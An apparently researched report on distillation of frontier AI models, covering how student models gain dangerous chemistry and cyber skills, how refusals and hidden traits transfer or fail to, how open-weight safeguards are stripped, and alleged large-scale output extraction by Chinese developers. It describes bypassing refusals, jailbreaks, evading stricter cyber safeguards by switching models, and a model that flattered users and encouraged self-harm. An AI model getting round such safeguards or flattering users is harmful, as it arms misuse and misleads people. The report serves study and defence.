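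The researchers also estimated how much the teacher's refusals had limited the student's gain. They trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B on harmless chemistry answers and another on weapons-related answers, which they obtained by bypassing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals and which excluded the agents in the test tasks. The copy trained on harmless answers recovered 33.7% of the gap, and the copy trained on weapons-related answers recovered 50.9%. By this estimate, restricting the student to permitted answers reduced its gain by about a third.

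The bypass used to trick the model into answering does not seem to have made its answers worse. On a set of harmless chemistry tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.85 with the bypass and 2.75 without it. Worse answers would have made the harmful data look less useful than it is. A teacher with stricter filters did not produce a weaker student either. A student trained on answers from a system with an additional layer of filters recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a student of a similar model without that layer.

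### How far to trust the numbers

All these percentages depend on how well someone can grade an answer about chemical weapons without testing it. The earlier study of filters counted how many expected technical terms an answer contained. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that an answer could include the right terms and still be useless, because a single wrong detail can ruin a procedure. When they planted realistic mistakes in good answers, the counting method lowered the score in only 10.5% of cases.

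They replaced the counting method with a language model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge compares an answer with reference answers from other strong models, one part of the task at a time, and gives a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the references. It lowered the score for about half of the planted mistakes. It also gave more cautious results, with Llama 3.3 70B recovering 38.8% of the gap when it would have recovered 61.5% under the counting method.

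The researchers then compared the judge with human specialists in chemical weapons, who chose the more useful answer in each of 120 pairs from four of the eight tasks. The judge agreed with them 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the counting method and 72% for picking the longer answer. Because length has so much influence, the researchers kept answers to about the same length in all but one experiment.

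The 88% supports the claim that fine-tuning improved the answers, but it is weaker evidence for any particular percentage of the performance gap recovered. That percentage depends on how much better one answer is than another, which the judge assessed less well. The rank correlation between its scores and the strength of the specialists' preferences was 0.54, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in exactly the same order. The 88% also comes from comparing two answers directly, while the study's main scores come from comparing each answer with references.

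The judge also missed about half of the planted mistakes, so if students make subtler mistakes than their teachers, the true gains are smaller than the reported ones. In 2023, students that copied ChatGPT's confident style fooled human raters in a similar way. Style can't explain most of the gain here, because answers from other fields with similar length and formatting helped the student much less, but it could explain some of it. A student given some of the teacher's answers in its prompt, without any fine-tuning, recovered up to 17.5% of the gap. A few examples can't teach a model much chemistry, so part of that improvement probably came from showing the student what a detailed answer looks like.

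The improvement may be modest in absolute terms. Kaunismaa and colleagues equate 0.14 points on the judge's scale with about 11% of the gap, which implies that the whole gap was only about 1.3 points. Recovering 38.8% of it would therefore add about half a point out of eight. A model could also match the strong model and still be wrong. On harmless tasks based on procedures from a chemistry journal, the published procedures scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.8.

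Eight tasks in one area of chemistry are also a small sample, and the models are old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B both date from 2024. It is hard to say how newer models would change the result. Teachers have improved, which gives students more to learn, but open-weight models have also improved and may already have some of the skills that Llama 3.3 70B gained from fine-tuning.

No other group appears to have published a replication or a detailed reply. Four of the six authors worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in persuading people that distillation is dangerous. But the study found a weakness in the safeguards on Anthropic's own models, and the main result held for four student models from three companies. The effect seems reasonably well established, at least for this kind of chemistry and models of this generation, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

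### How close the training data has to be

If training on a frontier model's good answers made a student model more dangerous whatever their subject, the developer could do little to prevent it except close the service. To test whether the subject matters, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on harmless answers from several fields and gave each copy the same eight weapons tasks.

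| Harmless answers used for training | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Part of chemistry closest to the test tasks | 33.7% |
| Same branch of chemistry, less similar material | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Another branch of chemistry | 11.2% |
| Another branch of chemistry, practical procedures | 7.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about three to five percentage points, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain. But moving to another branch of chemistry removed at least two-thirds of the gain.

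Biology looks like an exception at least partly because one of the eight tasks turned out to be mainly about a biological agent. The copy trained on biology did especially well on that task, which raised its average. On the tasks that concern chemistry, the benefit of training on biology was probably smaller than 16.9%.

Some of the remaining gains may come from skills that many fields share. Besides chemistry, the tasks required general laboratory and engineering knowledge, which a model can learn from answers about other subjects. The researchers examined the parts of three tasks where they expected this overlap and found higher scores on two tasks but not the third. They regard the evidence as mixed.

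Kaunismaa and colleagues call the fall-off "somewhat promising for defenders", because it suggests a developer might need to restrict only a limited range of harmless answers.

### Anthropic's broader claim

Anthropic has since made a claim that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report cited earlier, the company says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about them, because general reasoning affects performance on nearly every task. A student model that learns to reason better from answers about software may therefore improve at tasks nobody was trying to teach it.

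Anthropic attributes this to its own research but has not published the data. Its account doesn't identify the teacher or student model or the tests, or give the number of exchanges or the size of the gain. Anthropic's October post on its defences adds little on this point. In it, the company warns that distilled models could cause significant harm in biology and cybersecurity, but the misuse cases it links to involved people using Claude itself.

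The two findings are compatible if read literally. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that answers from more distant fields helped less, but even a gain of 7% or 17% would justify saying that such answers "can help". Exchanges that contain "little" about biology may also still contain some. The disagreement is over how much answers from unrelated subjects help. If they usually help only a little, a developer can concentrate on answers close to the dangerous ones, but if they help a lot, restricting particular subjects will not achieve much.

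### What could reconcile them

The amount of data is one candidate. Kaunismaa and colleagues used 5,000 answers, while Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone over three months. Even if only one in a thousand of those exchanges touched on a dangerous subject, that would be about 151,000, or thirty times the study's whole training set.

Kaunismaa and colleagues found that more data helped. On some tasks the student kept improving up to 10,000 examples, though on others it levelled off after 500. This was their only experiment that didn't control for answer length, so longer answers may explain part of the improvement. The examples also covered only chemistry close to the test tasks. Nobody has shown publicly that a very large number of answers from a distant field would keep adding to a student's dangerous capabilities, which might level off early and at a low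 level.

Training on reasoning traces is a more specific explanation. The student models in the chemistry study learned from finished answers, while the campaigns Anthropic describes targeted the model's reasoning. If student models learn habits of planning and checking from traces, those habits could help them in many subjects.

OpenAI has reported some evidence that exact reasoning traces teach student models more than summaries do in cybersecurity, a dangerous field. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, includes a section on protecting exact traces for cyber safety. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), the company trained students on coding and defensive security work, using supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning. Students that received the exact traces did better than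 those that received high-level summaries, though O'Shei doesn't say by how much. Defensive security is close to offensive security, so the result doesn't show that traces transfer capability between unrelated fields.

Traces might also leak information more directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) warns that hidden reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer. A model that leaves a dangerous detail out of its answer may have written it down while reasoning about whether to include it. Training data that includes the trace would then contain more dangerous information than the visible answer suggests.

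Anthropic's preferred explanation, general ability, is more convincing for cyber capabilities than for biological ones. Finding a flaw in a program requires many of the same skills as writing and debugging one. The campaigns mostly collected coding, data analysis and work with software tools, so a model could learn many relevant skills from their data even if it hardly mentioned attacks. By the standard of the chemistry study, this would be training on a neighbouring subject, so a large gain would not be surprising.

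Biology is harder to explain in this way, because better reasoning does not supply missing facts about organisms or laboratory practice. It could still help a student model that learned those facts in its initial training but uses them badly, and such a student would probably be large. Llama 3.3 70B did recover more of the gap than Llama 3.1 8B, which fits this idea, although the larger model's advantage could have other causes. The choice of test also matters, because general reasoning would help more with a biological task that is mostly data analysis or planning than with one that requires a detailed and correct procedure.

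At least one distiller's behaviour suggests that data on the target subject is still worth having. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, sought data on cyber skills before it released its GLM 5.3 model. It first tried Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the stronger cyber safeguards, and turned to models whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. Zhipu was already collecting Claude's reasoning on a large scale. If general reasoning had been enough to give its models the cyber skills it wanted, it would have had less reason to seek cyber data as well. Because Zhipu deliberately collected that data, GLM 5.3's cyber ability can't count as evidence of transfer from unrelated subjects.

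## Which safeguards and traits reach the student

When a student model learns dangerous skills from a closed teacher, most of the teacher's safeguards don't transfer. Filters and monitoring are part of the teacher's service, and usage rules are part of its contracts, so training on outputs can't copy them. Refusals are part of the teacher's behaviour, so a student can learn them, but only if they appear in its training data and its developer wants to keep them.

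### Filters, monitoring and usage rules

A student trains only on text that passed the teacher's filters, so its training data contains little sign of what those filters blocked. The teacher's developer also can't monitor how the student is used, because it sees only the requests that reach its own servers.

The student's developer can build its own filters. But if it publishes the weights, anyone running the model can easily switch those filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

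Usage rules bind only the people who accept them. According to Anthropic, the accounts in its February complaint broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, which gave it grounds to close the accounts. Someone who later downloads a student model trained on those accounts' exchanges has no agreement with Anthropic. The student's developer can attach its own licence but has no central way to check who uses the model or what for.

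*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of safeguard, which limits what a model knows. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data or try to make the model forget it afterwards. This protection partly carries over to the student, since a teacher can't pass on knowledge it lacks, but the student may have learned the same things in its own initial training.

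### Refusals

A student that trains on enough refusals will learn to refuse, but distillers have little reason to include them. Harmless questions rarely produce refusals, and a distiller who keeps only correct answers discards those few. Anthropic says distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". It published no measurements with that claim, but several research groups have tested parts of it.

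Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. The student then gave unsafe responses to 86% of 50 prompts asking for dangerous or unethical medical help, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student before this training.

The student became less safe than it was before training, so the training seems to have removed some of its caution. Part of the rise in unsafe answers may be because the student got better at answering medical questions of any kind. The experiment shows less about what a student would inherit from a well-protected teacher, because the teacher, Meditron, itself failed on two-thirds of the prompts.

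Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with three small models that already refused most harmful requests. They distilled larger models from the same families into these students, using harmless instructions and the teachers' full output probabilities. On the benchmark where each student worsened most, compliance with harmful requests rose from 16% to 51% for Gemma, from 12% to 40% for Llama and from 18% to 31% for Qwen. On other benchmarks, the increases were often only a few percentage points.

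The format of the training data made a large difference. The figures above come from data with the usual markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Without these markers, Gemma's rate rose only to 19% and Qwen's hardly changed, although Llama's still reached 30%.

Distillation may not be the main cause of the damage. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the same students on the same data without a teacher, Gemma's rate rose to 53% and Qwen's to 32%, about as high as with a teacher. Only Llama did clearly better without one, at 23%. Almost any further training can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer that wants its student to refuse has to test for this and repair any damage.

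Even distillation meant to improve safety can reduce it. The 2026 paper *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes student models trained on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. The students became less safe, although jailbreaks had succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. The paper hypothesizes that distillation amplified the teacher's small flaws, on top of the usual damage from fine-tuning.

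### Traits that the data never mentions

A student can also take on a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard responses that contain anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on the rest without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

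The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose both start at $\theta_0$, and fine-tuning gives the teacher a trait by shifting its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

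$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The second expression is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject tends to pull the student in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. If the two models start from different weights, the same shift in weights can mean something else in each, and the argument no longer holds.

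Experiments mostly show that traits transfer better when teacher and student share a starting point, though this isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did. Their median gain over matched controls was 35 percentage points. Between models with different architectures, only 14% of students beat every control, and the median gain among those was 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer to signals specific to each model.

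Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. The effect can also depend on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the opening instruction matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when there was no such instruction.

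A weakness in refusing harmful requests might spread in the same way as a fondness for wolves. König, Kazmi and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (June 2026), using two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They made several versions of each teacher, with refusals weakened by different amounts, and collected each version's answers to harmless prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of answers, starting from the same base model as the teacher, then tested teachers and students on 100 harmful requests.

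Their transfer ratio resembles the performance gap recovered in the chemistry study, but it measures lost safety:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's harmful-answer rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's rate} - \text{normal teacher's rate}}$$

A ratio of 0 means none of the weakness reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. The control student learned from the normal teacher's answers.

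| Model and state of the teacher | Teacher's harmful answers | Student's harmful answers | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, normal | 1% | 2% | – |
| Llama 2, partly weakened | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama 2, strongly weakened | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama 2, most weakened | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, normal | 4% | 6% | – |
| Qwen2.5, slightly weakened | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, partly weakened | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
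| Qwen2.5, strongly weakened | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5, most weakened | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Llama 2's student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, whereas Qwen2.5's student became steadily less safe as its teacher lost refusals. The study didn't include a randomly disturbed teacher for comparison, so any odd training data might have weakened the students. The most weakened Llama 2 teacher also produced garbled text 19% of the time, which makes the 0.32 less reliable than the 0.25.

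The control students trained only on harmless answers and kept almost all their refusals, unlike the students in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the control students' teacher was a copy of the same model, so training on its answers changed them little.

König and colleagues limit their conclusions to distillation within one model family. Outsiders who train an open-weight model on a closed model's answers are almost always working across families, so hidden traits should matter less to them. These traits matter more to a company distilling its own models, or to someone who trains a model on data from another model in the same family that no longer refuses harmful requests.

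### Whether student developers add safeguards of their own

Distillation tends to transfer a teacher model's capabilities but not its safeguards, because distillers select for ability. The student's developer can still train the finished model to refuse, even if the teacher's data lacked examples of refusal.

At least some of the developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation have done so. One is Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI, reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks.

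The protection was less consistent in other areas. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models in the comparison, though fewer than other Chinese models. That comparison favours the US models somewhat, because CAISI tested them with their providers' filters on and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Running GLM-5.2 this way is a fair test of what someone can do with the downloaded weights, but it doesn't show what Z.ai's own service would block.

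Moonshot, another company that Anthropic accuses, released Kimi K3 in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The network had no active defenders, but this capability makes the model's failure to refuse more serious.

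Results in other tests depended heavily on the kind of request. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, performed about as well as Claude on the best-known safety benchmarks. But NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. The later DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful request in *Security Stress Test*, but its refusals were easy to bypass.

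DeepSeek also seems to have used a teacher to add a restriction of its own. Anthropic reports that the company had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries, probably to train its models to steer away from those subjects. Developers can install the restrictions they care about, so the weaknesses in the safety tests probably reflect priorities and effort more than any limit of distillation.

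These developers' models do have safeguards, contrary to the broad claim that distilled models have none. Their refusals work fairly well against blunt requests but much less well against jailbreaks or technical tasks. The tests can't show which refusals came from a teacher's data and which the developer added later.

### What happens when the weights are public

Even good refusals protect an open-weight model only while its users leave them in place. Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit to measure what happens when someone removes them. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

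$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the model's score on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is the difference between $E$ without safeguards and $E$ with them.

The researchers tested Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, but versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so the safety training had suppressed answers and left the knowledge intact. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. At 95% compliance, those scores would give an $E$ of about 0.52 and 0.81, while at 5% both would be below 0.05. Testing models with their refusals intact therefore hides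 most of the difference between a weak model and a strong one. The Qwen2.5 family showed a similar pattern.

These figures measure risk only roughly, because choosing the right option is easier than giving someone workable instructions. One method of removing safeguards also lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though another left it almost unchanged. Still, the formula shows how distillation and open release combine, since distillation can raise a student's accuracy and anyone with the weights can then raise its compliance.

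Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show why an open release is hard to undo. After an update in April 2025, the closed GPT-4o became excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues were writing.

The same applies to a distilled student. If the teacher's developer discovers that someone trained an open-weight model on the teacher's outputs, it can close the accounts that collected them, and the student's developer may agree to withdraw the model or publish a safer version. Neither step removes the capability from copies that people already have. The loss is permanent because the student's developer published the weights; if it had kept them private, it could still add filters or shut the service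 down.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo them in any model, so these methods can only make removal harder. Keeping dangerous material out of a model's initial training looks more durable. In some studies it substantially reduced knowledge of dangerous biology, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether unsafe capabilities can still emerge from filtered data. Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry results suggest that they can, at least in part, so a developer who filters training data would also have to consider what the student model later learns from a teacher's harmless answers.

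## How rival developers have collected outputs

Distillation can give a student model its teacher's skills without the teacher's safeguards, but this is a practical problem only if someone collects a closed model's outputs in bulk and trains on them. Most public information about this comes from US companies and agencies that accuse Chinese developers of doing it. These companies and agencies have published a good deal about how the outputs were allegedly collected and how many there were, but much less about what the student models learned from them.

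### How the outputs leave

The simplest way to collect outputs is to open an account and send prompts. Chinese developers can't openly do this with Claude, because Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's reports therefore describe fraudulent accounts, opened with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. Some requests came through API keys stolen from legitimate customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

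Rival developers can also collect outputs through large cloud companies, which resell access to leading models, and through aggregators, which offer many companies' models through a single connection. The three agencies say Chinese developers have used both. A teacher model's developer usually knows less about customers who buy access this way than about those who sign up directly.

Proxy services, known as "transfer stations", resell model access to people in places where the developer does not sell it. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Many customers of such services presumably just want to use the model. The US think tank SCSP notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the presence of a proxy service does not prove that all its customers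 are distilling.

A proxy service handles every request and response, so it can keep copies and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors and used them in its distillation work. The users who wrote the prompts may not have known that anyone was recording them. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to harvest exchanges, which is plausible, though MiniMax could also have built it to make money by reselling access to popular models.

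Some developers have collected outputs by sending their own customers' requests to a rival's model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users who reached its models through coding tools. Xiaomi seems to have answered customers with its own MiMo models but later replayed their sessions to Claude and kept Claude's responses. Most of the replaying began as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to attract developers whose work it could reuse.

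The forwarded material included live credentials for a Russian government database. It also included surveillance data from a user who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic thinks this user was probably linked to the Chinese military. Such users are unlikely to have knowingly sent this material to an American company, which makes the claim of secret forwarding more believable. If the claim is right, some people judging Kimi at the time were unknowingly judging Claude.

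Forwarding users' prompts and buying transcripts both spare a rival developer the hard work of finding good prompts, because real users supply them. A company that buys transcripts also never has to contact the teacher's developer, who sees only a genuine customer request, such as one for help with some code.

### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot targeted these too, along with computer vision and data for agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek focused on reasoning and grading.

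Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, account and request data, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

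Alibaba soon passed all three. SCSP cites a June disclosure in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to people affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's September report gave new figures for five companies. The daily averages below treat "May to July" as three full months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
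|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. Adding the 28.8 million from June would count some of them twice, because the two periods overlap. Anthropic gave no figures for SenseTime or for MiniMax's proxy service.

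The table understates DeepSeek's place in the ranking. Its total is about half of Moonshot's but covers two weeks instead of three months, so its daily rate was more than three times as high. DeepSeek's July total is also about 80 times what Anthropic attributed to it in February. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, and some may be forwarded customer traffic, which Anthropic does not separate from other requests.

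An exchange is not the same as a training example. An agent working on a single programming task may send dozens of requests, each counted as an exchange. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training infrastructure and research new model designs, which could speed up its work without putting any of Claude's text into a model. Several companies shared proxy networks, so dividing the traffic between them requires some judgement. For example, Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in a pool of accounts that Alibaba was using.

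Even so, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens if they averaged as many tokens each as Interconnects estimated for the February campaigns. If only one token in a hundred were usable, Alibaba would still have three to nine times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models of 2025. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to have limited Alibaba's student models.

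Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much the transcripts improved those models. Only Anthropic has the full logs behind the counts, and SCSP labels all such figures "provider-reported allegations".

### Zhipu's search for cyber skills

Most of these campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, capabilities that developers of closed models sell freely. Zhipu also tried to extract a capability that safeguards are supposed to restrict.

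Anthropic reports that Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days in June to extract reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu then used Claude to clean the traces for training its GLM models, and Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning process. Zhipu also used Claude to write tasks with solutions, filter training data and judge other models' outputs.

Later, ahead of the release of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers prepared a set of practice hacking challenges and looked for a strong model to solve them. They first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model. Fable has stricter cyber safeguards than Anthropic's other public models, and these disrupted enough of the attempts that Zhipu eventually gave up on it. The researchers switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and the leading model of another US company, which Anthropic does not name. According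 to Anthropic, they chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. They mainly targeted the unnamed company's model and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade its answers.

The safeguards on Fable worked in that Zhipu stopped trying to learn cyber skills from it, but Zhipu could still learn from other models. How much the safeguards protected depends on how good the best alternative was. If the unnamed model was nearly as skilled as Fable, Zhipu lost little by switching. Zhipu's workaround included an older Anthropic model, so a developer that strengthens the safeguards on its newest model may also have to look at the older models it still sells.

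Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports a warning from Anthropic that Zhipu's finished model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Mythos is a more capable model that Anthropic does not offer to the general public, and the company says it has seen no attempts to distil it. If both claims are right, GLM-5.3 reached that level without Mythos's answers. Zhipu may have picked out the best solutions from weaker teacher models, or most of GLM-5.3's ability may have come from Zhipu's own reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't report how many solutions Zhipu obtained or whether GLM-5.3 was trained on them.

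### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google describe the same kind of activity but give far smaller numbers. In a February memo to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways" and had used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions, as quoted by Just Security. OpenAI, like Anthropic, accepts distillation in general. In the memo, it objects to the use of its outputs for "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

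On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), the first signs appeared on 1 July. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

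Google reported in February that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. Computer Weekly says the aim was to replicate the model's reasoning in languages other than English. Google called such extraction a form of intellectual property theft but did not name any group.

These numbers are far smaller than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, but the companies counted different things, so the figures can't show which company lost the most. Google described a single campaign, and OpenAI counted prompts that fitted one pattern over two days. Prompts that each yield a full reasoning trace may also be more useful to a distiller than ordinary ones.

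The three companies agree on the general pattern, and OpenAI and Anthropic separately accuse both DeepSeek and Moonshot. This makes it hard to believe that the companies entirely invented the pattern or mistook ordinary traffic for it. The case for large-scale collection is fairly strong, even though outsiders can't check any particular number.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation so far. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the core of the Chinese developers' strategy, which went further than US companies had. They also advised US companies on detecting and hindering such campaigns.

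For each company the agencies list the American models it used, and this makes part of the accusation possible to check. DeepSeek's list is for R1 and V3, its main models of 2025. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", and they themselves date R1 to early 2025. But most of the listed models came out after R1 did:

| Listed as a source for R1 and V3 | Release |
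|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| *DeepSeek-R1 itself* | *January 2025* |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The last three models fall outside the period the agencies themselves gave. The list could still be accurate, because it covers R1 and V3 together and DeepSeek kept updating both. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, could have contributed to a later version of V3, but not to the original R1 that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

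What remains of the list offers little support for the claim that R1's reasoning came from American models, though DeepSeek may well have trained on their outputs before R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are ordinary chat models that don't produce long reasoning traces, and OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, o1, is not on the list. R1 was known mainly for mathematics and programming, while the skills that the agencies say DeepSeek extracted are mostly in areas such as legal work, creative writing, question answering and coaching.

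The list for Moonshot is flawed in a different way, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to train on that model's outputs, so at least one entry doesn't belong in a list of malicious extraction.

The agencies also say DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. At the prices used earlier, buying a few billion tokens would add only hundreds of thousands of dollars. The agencies' criticism is stronger if they mean the research that the data replaced, which would have cost far more than the tokens.

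The agencies' dates raise fewer problems for the other companies. They say that StepFun collected outputs from Claude and GPT-5 models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. They also report that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

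It is unclear how much independent evidence the advisory adds to what the companies had already said. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly backed the investigation. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but a reader can't tell which claims rest on it and which on the companies' logs.

### Denials and interests

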